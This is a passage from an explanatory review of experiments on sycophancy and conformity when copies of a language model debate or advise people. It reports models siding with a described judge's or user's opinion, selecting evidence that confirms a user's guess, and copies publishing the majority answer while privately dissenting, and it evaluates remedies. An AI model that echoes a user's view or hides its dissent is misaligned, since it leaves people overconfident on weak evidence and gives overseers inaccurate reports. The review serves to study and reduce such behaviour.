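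The four models rarely argued against their own opinion when the prompt said nothing about the judge, but all did so much more often when it described a judge who disagreed with them. Carro and colleagues plot these rates without giving the numbers, but report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The prompt also told the models to convince the judge and win, so choosing the judge's side was a sensible strategy. The models can evidently adapt to a judge's opinion, much as Tetlock's participants adapted to a known audience, but they might do so less when someone simply asks for advice.

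This design resembles the four-cell comparison, with a described judge in place of the user and an expected opponent in place of the group. Claude and Gemini abandoned their own opinion less often when they expected an opponent than when they were sole advisers, while the two OpenAI models did so more often. Expecting a debate therefore seems to have reduced the judge's influence on the first two models and increased it on the others. But the models chose their side before anyone had argued, so these differences don't measure the effect of the debate itself. The opponents were also different models, not copies.

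Claude 3.5 Haiku decided every debate, rather than the judges in these descriptions, and was told to be objective but given no invented personality. No humans took part. Haiku sided with each model more often when that model was defending its own opinion. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Haiku may instead have shared the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debating model's own opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A copy that adopts the user's view against its own may therefore argue for it quite well.

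Although o3 argued both sides of every question, it won 80% of its debates against Gemini, so a verdict depended partly on which side had the better debater. Using two copies of one model would remove this distortion, but not the effect of speaking order. When the debaters took turns, Haiku clearly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings.

### Readers who start with the wrong answer

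A year later, the same group had people read debates between two copies of one model. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about technologies that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

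Each reader first chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned to each statement, and chose again. Each copy wrote three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers instructed the copies to keep their positions consistent, because they feared that two truthful copies would otherwise move towards agreement. Another group of readers questioned a single copy that argued for one assigned statement.

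| | Debate between two copies | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 readers | 16 readers |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 readers | 18 readers |
| Average confidence | rose from 58 to 68 | rose from 57 to 73 |

After the debate, 35% of the readers who had been wrong switched answers, compared with 11% of those who had been right. With the single adviser, the rates were 41% and 44%. Some readers might have switched if asked again without a debate, but people who are guessing again should abandon right and wrong answers about equally often. The debate therefore helped readers tell the true statement from the false one, while the adviser persuaded people whether or not it was right and raised their confidence the most.

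The adviser was an advocate, though, and argued for the false statement about half the time. An ordinary assistant that tried to answer correctly would probably have done much better. Readers of the debate were right only 57.6% of the time, and with 92 people the margin of error is about ten points, so they may have done no better than guessing. Among the 45 who began with a false belief about the technology in general, such as that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft, the share of right answers rose from 20% to 44%, but a rise in so small a group could be chance.

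Neither copy was told what the reader believed, so neither could appeal to it. The experiment is good evidence that two opposed copies can move people away from a mistaken belief that the copies weren't told about. Repeating the experiment with the reader's first answer in both prompts would show how much of the benefit remains when the debaters can flatter the reader.

Human judges are expensive, so developers may use a weaker model instead. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When a prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic and told it to answer from that point of view, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after it. It may have been following the instructions in the prompt.

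Assigning debaters opposite sides removes peer conformity, but it can return when several copies judge the debate together. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts after reading a debate. Copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer less often (11.1%) than a wrong one (27.8%), although those judges also had different invented personalities.

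### Several agents that agree

A person who reads the result of an ordinary multi-agent debate usually sees agreement. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) measured how people respond to such agreement. Participants made 50 predictions each, such as whether a person with a given age, job and education earned more than $50,000. They then read advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. The advisers were simple prediction programs, not language models. Each was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

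In the income task, people who disagreed with the majority of a panel of three advisers switched to the majority's answer 84% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 44% of the time when one adviser dissented. When people were right and the majority was wrong, they kept their answer 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% of the time against a split one. The pattern was the same but weaker in two other tasks, on reoffending and dating. Panels of five advisers made people no more accurate than panels of three.

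These advisers had learned from different samples of the data, so their agreement was at least some evidence that they were right. Agreement among copies that have read the same remark is weaker evidence, but it looks the same to a reader. If discussion turns a 4–1 split among copies into 5–0, it removes the dissent that made Tsuchiya and Baba's participants more willing to trust themselves.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents supported the person's opinion on one topic and opposed it on the other. They used the same scripted arguments however many of them there were, so five agents divided up what a single agent would have said.

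| Change in opinion, in points on a six-point scale | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents disagreed: shift towards the agents | −0.16 | +0.51 | no reliable difference from one agent |
| Agents agreed: shift away from neutral | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.58 |

People moved further towards three agents than towards one when the agents disagreed with them. When the agents agreed with them, five agents made people's opinions more extreme than three did, but three had a smaller effect than one, and the difference between five and one was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). This is at best weak evidence that a larger group amplifies a reader's opinion more than a single agent making the same points.

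People also felt more pressure to agree with five agents than with one, though they did not report relying more on the agents' information. One participant said they felt briefly excluded when the host announced that "Bella, Cody and Nathan all agree". Age may explain part of the difference in pressure, because the five-agent group was younger (an average of 32 years, compared with 38 in the one-agent group) and younger people within it tended to report more pressure.

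Seeing agents change their minds may persuade people more than seeing them agree from the start. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites an experiment in which people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a robot persuade another agent than when it tried to persuade them directly. If the same is true of text, a transcript in which two doubtful copies come to accept a person's view could reassure that person more than one in which five copies shared it from the start. This is uncertain, because earlier experiments on whether people conform to groups of robots gave mixed results.

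### What five matching answers are worth

Five matching recommendations should reassure her more if they were made independently. Suppose she thinks repair and replacement are equally likely to be the better choice, and that a heating engineer picks the better one 70% of the time. One engineer who says "replace" makes the odds 7 to 3 in favour of replacement. Each further engineer who independently agrees multiplies the odds by 7/3, so five make the odds (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1.

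Now suppose that a model is also right 70% of the time, but that its copies always give the same answer as one another. Five copies then give her no more information than one does, and even less if they have read her remark. If her remark makes them recommend replacement 90% of the time when it is the better choice and 80% of the time when it isn't, their agreement on replacement makes the odds only 9 to 8 that it is the better choice.

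| Who says "replace" | Odds in favour | Probability that replacement is better |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent engineers | 69 to 1 | 99% |
| Five identical copies that don't know her view | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| Five identical copies that have read her remark | 9 to 8 | 53% |

If she treats the copies in the last row like the engineers in the first row, she will be almost certain with almost no evidence. She would learn more from a recommendation to repair. The copies recommend repair 20% of the time when repair is better and 10% of the time when it isn't, so that recommendation would lower the probability that replacement is better from 50% to 33%. Real copies don't always match, so five usually give her a little more evidence than one, but each is still less informative if it tends to repeat her view.

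### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

The copies will also give the human reasons, which can mislead her even if they are all true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out what happens to a perfectly rational person who doesn't know that her assistant is selecting evidence to fit her guess.

1. She has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each possible explanation h a probability p(h | d₀). She tells the assistant one explanation, h*, chosen with those probabilities.
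2. The assistant gives her new evidence, d₁, drawn from p(d | h*), which is the evidence she could expect if her guess were true.
3. She believes that d₁ is a fair sample of the world, so she updates by Bayes' rule. Her new probability for each explanation is proportional to p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀).

Her new probabilities equal her old ones when averaged over every guess she might have made and all the evidence she might then receive. People who use such an assistant therefore get no closer to the truth on average. But each person who keeps receiving evidence selected for the same guess becomes increasingly sure of it. The mathematics resembles the urn model of debate, in which the average stays constant while individual runs drift.

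Suppose the boiler is either worn out or has one faulty valve, and the woman thinks both equally likely. A piece of evidence points to wear 80% of the time if the boiler is worn out and 20% if only the valve is faulty. If she guesses that the boiler is worn out, one selected piece of evidence raises her belief in wear to 68% on average. If she guesses the valve, her belief in wear falls to 32% on average, so the average over both guesses is still 50%. Five pieces selected for the guess that the boiler is worn out would typically include four signs of wear and one of a faulty valve, which would make her about 98% sure that it is worn out, even if only the valve is faulty.

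Five copies that each contribute one such piece of evidence could raise her confidence to 98% in a single round, but so could a single copy that lists all five pieces. Adding copies therefore amplifies the problem only if they find more evidence for her view, or if she trusts five sources more than one. Song and colleagues tested only the second possibility, because their agents shared a fixed set of arguments.

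Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to discover its rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their guess and how sure they were, and the chatbot showed them another sequence that obeyed the true rule. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", 8-10-12 would confirm the guess and 2-8-14 would contradict it.

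| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The chatbot with no instruction on how to choose had about the same effect as the one told to confirm. People became slightly more confident, although nearly all of them were wrong. The comparison of confidence is imperfect, because 16% of the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw confirming sequences. The experiment also used a puzzle about even numbers rather than a decision that people care about, and each person talked to only one chatbot.

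The last two rows suggest a limit to how much an opposing debater can help a reader. People who saw sequences chosen to contradict their guess found the rule about half as often as those who saw random ones. A copy that argues against the woman's view still chooses its evidence based on that view, so she might learn more from a copy that was not given her view.

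## Experiments with procedures meant to preserve disagreement

Suppose that after reading the woman's remark, four of five copies recommend replacing the boiler, and the fifth drops its objection during the debate. It may have withheld the objection, copied its peers, or given too much weight to answers that all came from the same remark. Researchers have changed the debate procedure to counter each of these possible causes, and a change that works is some evidence of which cause was responsible. Nearly all of these studies measured accuracy or the variety of answers. Kasprova and colleagues did measure agreement with a user when they ranked peers by sycophancy, but the experiments below included no user opinion, so they provide only indirect evidence about amplification.

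### Dissent that copies keep private

In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up hiring panels of five copies of one model. Every copy read a briefing that listed three findings in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Each copy also had private notes, and the five sets of notes together showed that more findings favoured the stronger candidate. The briefing resembles a user's misleading remark because every copy reads it, but copies discussing a user's question about a boiler have no private notes that could correct the remark.

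The panels talked for three rounds. In each round, a copy published a recommendation and could share one of its notes. Mansuri and colleagues also asked each copy for its own answer in a separate query, and told it that nobody on the panel would see the reply. They counted a copy as withholding dissent if its last private answer differed from the majority's but it then published the majority's answer.

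Their mathematical model predicts when a few right copies can win over a wrong majority. It uses three rates:

- c is how often a copy that disagrees with the majority publishes the majority's answer anyway.
- a is how often such a copy also adopts that answer in private.
- γ is how much more often copies that see dissent correct a mistake than make one.

If copies withhold dissent with probability c, a small minority of correct copies is multiplied by 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ each round, so it grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, that threshold is 0.55. A correct minority of 10% then grows to 12.7% in one round if copies withhold dissent 30% of the time, and shrinks to 7.2% if they withhold it 80% of the time.

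Across nine models, the further a panel's withholding rate was above this threshold, the less accuracy it gained from discussion. Mansuri and colleagues plot the withholding rates but don't give exact figures. The rates rose when the prompt told copies to value agreement and fell when it told them to answer honestly even if they were alone in their answer. The pattern held on two other tests and was unclear on a third.

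To check that withholding caused the loss, they also controlled what four of the models published. When the program replaced every copy's public answer with the majority's, the panel gained almost nothing from discussion. When it published the private answers instead, only GPT-4o-mini gained more than usual. The other three, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave matching public and private answers, so hidden dissent seems to be a minor problem in these newer models.

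The counts of "withholding" also include copies that had really changed their answers, since a copy's private answer could change in the same round. In the models that reason before answering, most of the counted cases were of this kind, with both the private answer and the shared evidence supporting the majority. These models had a different weakness. They mostly shared notes that supported their own answer, as Burnstein and Vinokur's theory assumes people do. In all six models that Mansuri and colleagues tested with reasoning switched off or reduced, the panel gained more from discussion under that setting.

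The honesty instruction worked better in the hiring panels than similar instructions did in other experiments. Wynn and colleagues promised agents a reward for correct answers, and *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* varied how agreeable its agents were, but neither change helped much. The instruction may have had more effect in the hiring panels because a dissenting copy often knew something the others did not.

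If the woman's remark changed only what copies published, a vote on their private answers would remove its effect. But the remark would probably change their private answers too, because it would still be in the prompt for the private query, and the independent-grader test by Shapira and colleagues suggests that privacy makes little difference. A private vote could even make matters worse, since copies in the groups with stubborn agents gave the false answer in private more often than they endorsed it in public.

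### Rewriting the question to reduce copying

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, tried to stop agents from copying one another by rewriting the question during the debate. In their first tests, GPT-4o debated the smaller GPT-4o mini, and agents copied each other's answers in 21 to 42% of the possible cases, depending on the test. Their method checks the debate for three patterns: most agents repeat their answers without agreeing, most swap answers, or agents adopt a peer's answer with a nearly identical explanation. If any of these appears, a GPT-4o model they trained for the purpose rewrites the question, and the agents continue with the new wording.

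This table gives accuracy for groups of copies, averaged over six tests of 100 questions each.

| Group | Ordinary debate | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of GPT-4o | 63.7% | 68.5% |
| Three copies of Llama 3 | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Five copies of Mistral-7B | 31.8% | 45.3% |

Copying fell by 7 to 30% after the program rewrote the question. Pitre and colleagues report the number of rounds only for a group of three different models. That group averaged 2.1 rounds before the rewriting and about one more after it, for a total of 3.1, compared with 2.8 in ordinary debate. The rewriting did make the group more accurate.

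Less copying probably did not cause the gain in accuracy, because the rewriting also made the questions easier. One question hid a family relationship in a story about a homemade dinner. The new version stated that Wayne was Johanna's husband and Henry was Wayne's father, then asked what Henry was to Johanna. Agents that read this have little to disagree about. The rewriter was also trained on questions with known answers. In one comparison, GPT-4o scored 55% with the trained rewriter and 38% with a rewriter that had only a general instruction to make the question clearer.

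Nobody could train a rewriter this way for the boiler question, because the best choice depends partly on the owner. But a rewriter that removes irrelevant details might also remove her remark that she leans towards replacement, and this would be easy to check.

### Starting with more varied answers

Copies may agree too soon because they begin with the same answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* addresses this by drawing ten first answers from one model and choosing five that include as many different answers as possible. If eight of the ten answers are "replace" and two are "repair", five picked at random would include no "repair" 22% of the time, but this method always includes at least one.

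The method raised the chance that at least one of the five starting answers was right from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. The average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61 for Qwen and from 1.92 to 2.32 for Llama. Without the method, debates that happened to start with more varied answers gained slightly more accuracy, but the correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.02) and were statistically significant only because the sample included more than 26,000 questions.

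The method would weaken the user's influence on the first answers whenever at least one copy disagreed with her, but if all ten said "replace", it would have no other answer to choose. It also promotes rare answers whether they are right or wrong, so it would weaken agreement with a well-informed user just as much. In the 8–2 example, at least three of the five chosen answers would still be "replace", so the woman would get the same recommendation unless the debate changed some of them.

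### Letting confident copies count for more

The same study also had each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10, so that its peers could give more weight to answers it was sure of. In the urn model of debate, this amounts to adding more balls for confident answers. Suppose that 40% of the answers are right. If every answer has the same confidence, right answers supply 40% of the new balls and the average belief stays where it was. The result changes if confidence differs:

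- With a confidence of 8 for right answers and 4 for wrong ones, right answers supply 57% of the new balls.
- With a confidence of 4 for right answers and 8 for wrong ones, they supply only 25%.

Stated confidence helps only if it tracks correctness, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. The researchers trained the copies with a reward of log(w) for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one, where w is the stated confidence as a fraction. A copy that is right 70% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 7 out of 10. They also rewarded copies for giving the right final answer after seeing their peers' confidence.

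The table shows average accuracy on six tests, with groups of five copies.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Both changes made debate slightly better than a plain vote, but neither comparison is quite fair. Choosing varied first answers means generating ten answers instead of five. The copies with trained confidence had also practised on material from four of the six tests, while the voting copies had no extra training. A better comparison is with copies that started from varied answers and had similar training without the reward for confidence. These scored 74.0% with Qwen and 70.0% with Llama, so the reward added about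 two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

With a user present, the copies' confidence might track her opinion instead of the truth. If 60% of the copies answer "replace" with a confidence of 8 because she agrees with them, and the others answer "repair" with a confidence of 5, then "replace" supplies 71% of the new balls. Weighting by confidence would then amplify her influence. An experimenter could check for this before any debate by asking single copies for their answer and confidence with and without her remark.

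### Training copies to criticise better

Copies can also fail to recognise a good objection when they read one. *Learning from Self-Debate* trains a model to tell good arguments from bad ones by having it debate its own answers. For each mathematics problem, the model writes eight solutions. It then reads two of them, one with its most common answer and one with its second most common, and is rewarded if its next answer is right. The order of the two is random so that the model can't learn to prefer the first.

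The reasoning behind this again uses the urn. After reading its peers' answers, each copy also adds balls based on its own critique of them. Suppose a copy's belief in the right answer is 40%, its urn holds five balls, and it reads five answers, each of which adds a ball. If its critique adds five more balls and puts 40% of them on the right answer, its expected belief stays at 40%. If the critique puts three of the five on the right answer instead of two, its expected belief rises by 1/15, to about 47%. Each further round helps less because the urn is fuller. In the next round, one extra ball on the right answer adds only 1/25.

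The researchers compared this training with ordinary training on the same mathematics problems. The figures are averages over four sets of competition problems, with five copies debating for one round.

| Model | Training | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| | Self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
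| | Self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| | Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

Self-debate training raised the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that changed from wrong to right (5.3% to 9.4%) and lowered the share that changed from right to wrong (3.3% to 2.2%). If training had only made copies more stubborn or more willing to change, both shares should have moved in the same direction. Of the results for these remedies, this is the best evidence that copies can learn to respond to the quality of an argument instead of its popularity.

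The benefit of debate mostly disappeared outside mathematics. On four other multiple-choice tests, debate raised scores by 0.2 points among copies with self-debate training and lowered them by 1.2 points after ordinary training. Debate also made Qwen3-4B's copies less accurate on the easiest of the four mathematics sets, where wrong solutions were longer than right ones and the other copies seemed to move towards them.

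The method needs questions with known answers. Researchers could extend it to sycophancy by adding a user's wrong opinion to some training problems and a correct one to others, so that the copies don't learn to always oppose the user. A copy that learned to reject bad arguments in mathematics might still accept the woman's preference, because she gives no argument for it.

### Mixing models

Different models make more varied mistakes than copies of one model do, and they yield to users at different rates, so a mixed group seems a natural remedy. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this with 80 teams of three different small models. Each team debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The control was a vote among the same number of independent answers from the same three models.

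Mixed teams scored 88.4% with debate and 89.4% with a vote, so debate did slightly worse, by a small but statistically reliable margin. Same-model groups showed much the same pattern, scoring 84.4% with debate and 84.8% with a vote among nine copies, compared with 80.4% for a single copy. The mixed teams' higher vote score doesn't show that mixing models helps, because the two kinds of group did not use exactly the same set of models. Across the mixed teams, accuracy depended on how capable the members were, not on how much they differed.

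When the majority was wrong after the first round, mixed-model groups overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for same-model groups. Part of this difference may be due to a strong model correcting two weak ones, which can't happen among copies. The questions could also contribute, since a question that most copies of a model get wrong is probably hard for that model.

Simpler ways of making copies differ did not help. Using a range of sampling temperatures changed accuracy by less than half a point on average. Giving copies personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, lowered accuracy. Three nearly identical personas lowered it by 4 to 7 points on three of the tests, and the most varied personas lowered it somewhat less. Varying the personas also did not change how much the copies disagreed in the first round, so a prompt that makes copies sound different may not lead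 them to different answers.

Other studies have reached different results on how much mixing models helps. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), mixed groups beat the best single-model group of the same size on formal logic. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that most mixed groups scored between the worst and the best same-model group. *PACE* (2026) re-examined an earlier result that favoured mixing, in which each agent's reply came at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. The mixture beat the better of the two models in three debate procedures and lost to it in a fourth. The earlier study had compared mixed debate only with a single answer, not with a vote that used the same amount of compute.

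If models simply vote, a mixed group should also agree with the user less often than copies of the most deferential model and more often than copies of the least deferential one. Suppose that three models independently side with the user 80%, 50% and 10% of the time. A majority vote among one copy of each sides with the user 45% of the time, compared with 90% for three copies of the most deferential model and 3% for three copies of the least deferential one. Mixing models can therefore reduce the risk for a developer who doesn't know which one defers least, but if the developer does know, using that model alone is better, provided that it is also accurate.

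### Hiding the user's opinion

All these procedures still show the user's remark to every copy. A more direct remedy would be to hide it from some or all of them, but no published experiment seems to have tried this in a group. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2026) proposes anonymising the participants in a debate, which hides who gave each answer but not what the user thinks.

Hiding her opinion would also show how much of the group's agreement comes directly from her remark and how much comes through the other copies. An experimenter could save the other copies' first answers from runs with and without her remark, then show each set to new copies, half of which have read the remark. The percentages in this invented example are the share of new copies that recommend replacement.

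| | Peers had not read her remark | Peers had read her remark |
|---|---|---|
| The new copy has not read it | 30% | 38% |
| The new copy has read it | 50% | 65% |

Reading the remark moves a copy by 20 points when its peers have not read it. When only the peers have read it, they move the copy by 8 points. When both have read it, the copy moves by 35 points, 7 more than the sum of the separate effects, so reading the remark also makes a copy easier for like-minded peers to persuade. These effects cannot be separated in an ordinary debate, which gives only the 30% and 65% figures. The program would also have to delete phrases such as "since you prefer a new boiler" from the saved answers, or the peers would openly pass on her opinion.

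Hiding the human's opinion from only some of the copies may not protect them if they then debate, because a copy that saw it can sway the others, as the single misled copy did in Becker and colleagues' groups. But hiding it from even one copy could help. That copy is more likely to object, and the result with a single dissenter in *Not Just RLHF* suggests that its objection could help the others keep theirs.

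Deleting one sentence may not be enough. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that single models tended to agree with a user more when the prompt contained any information about that user, even if it revealed nothing about the user's worldview. Many chatbots keep a profile of each user from earlier conversations, and the program would have to hide that profile too.

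If her opinion is informative, hiding it can make the copies less accurate. Suppose she picks the better option 70% of the time and a copy that ignores her picks it 60% of the time, independently. If both favour replacement, the odds that it is better are 7/3 × 3/2, or 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 78%. A copy that never sees her view can't do better than 60%. But she can still combine the copies' answer with her own view, and she can do this more reliably if they haven't already counted her opinion.

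She can't make up for missing facts so easily. If she writes that she leans towards replacement because an engineer found a crack in the heat exchanger, the copies need to be told about the crack. One copy could pass on the facts without her conclusion, but it will have read the conclusion and might select facts that support it. And if she leans that way because she hates cold mornings, her preference is part of the question, and copies that don't know about it will give her worse advice.
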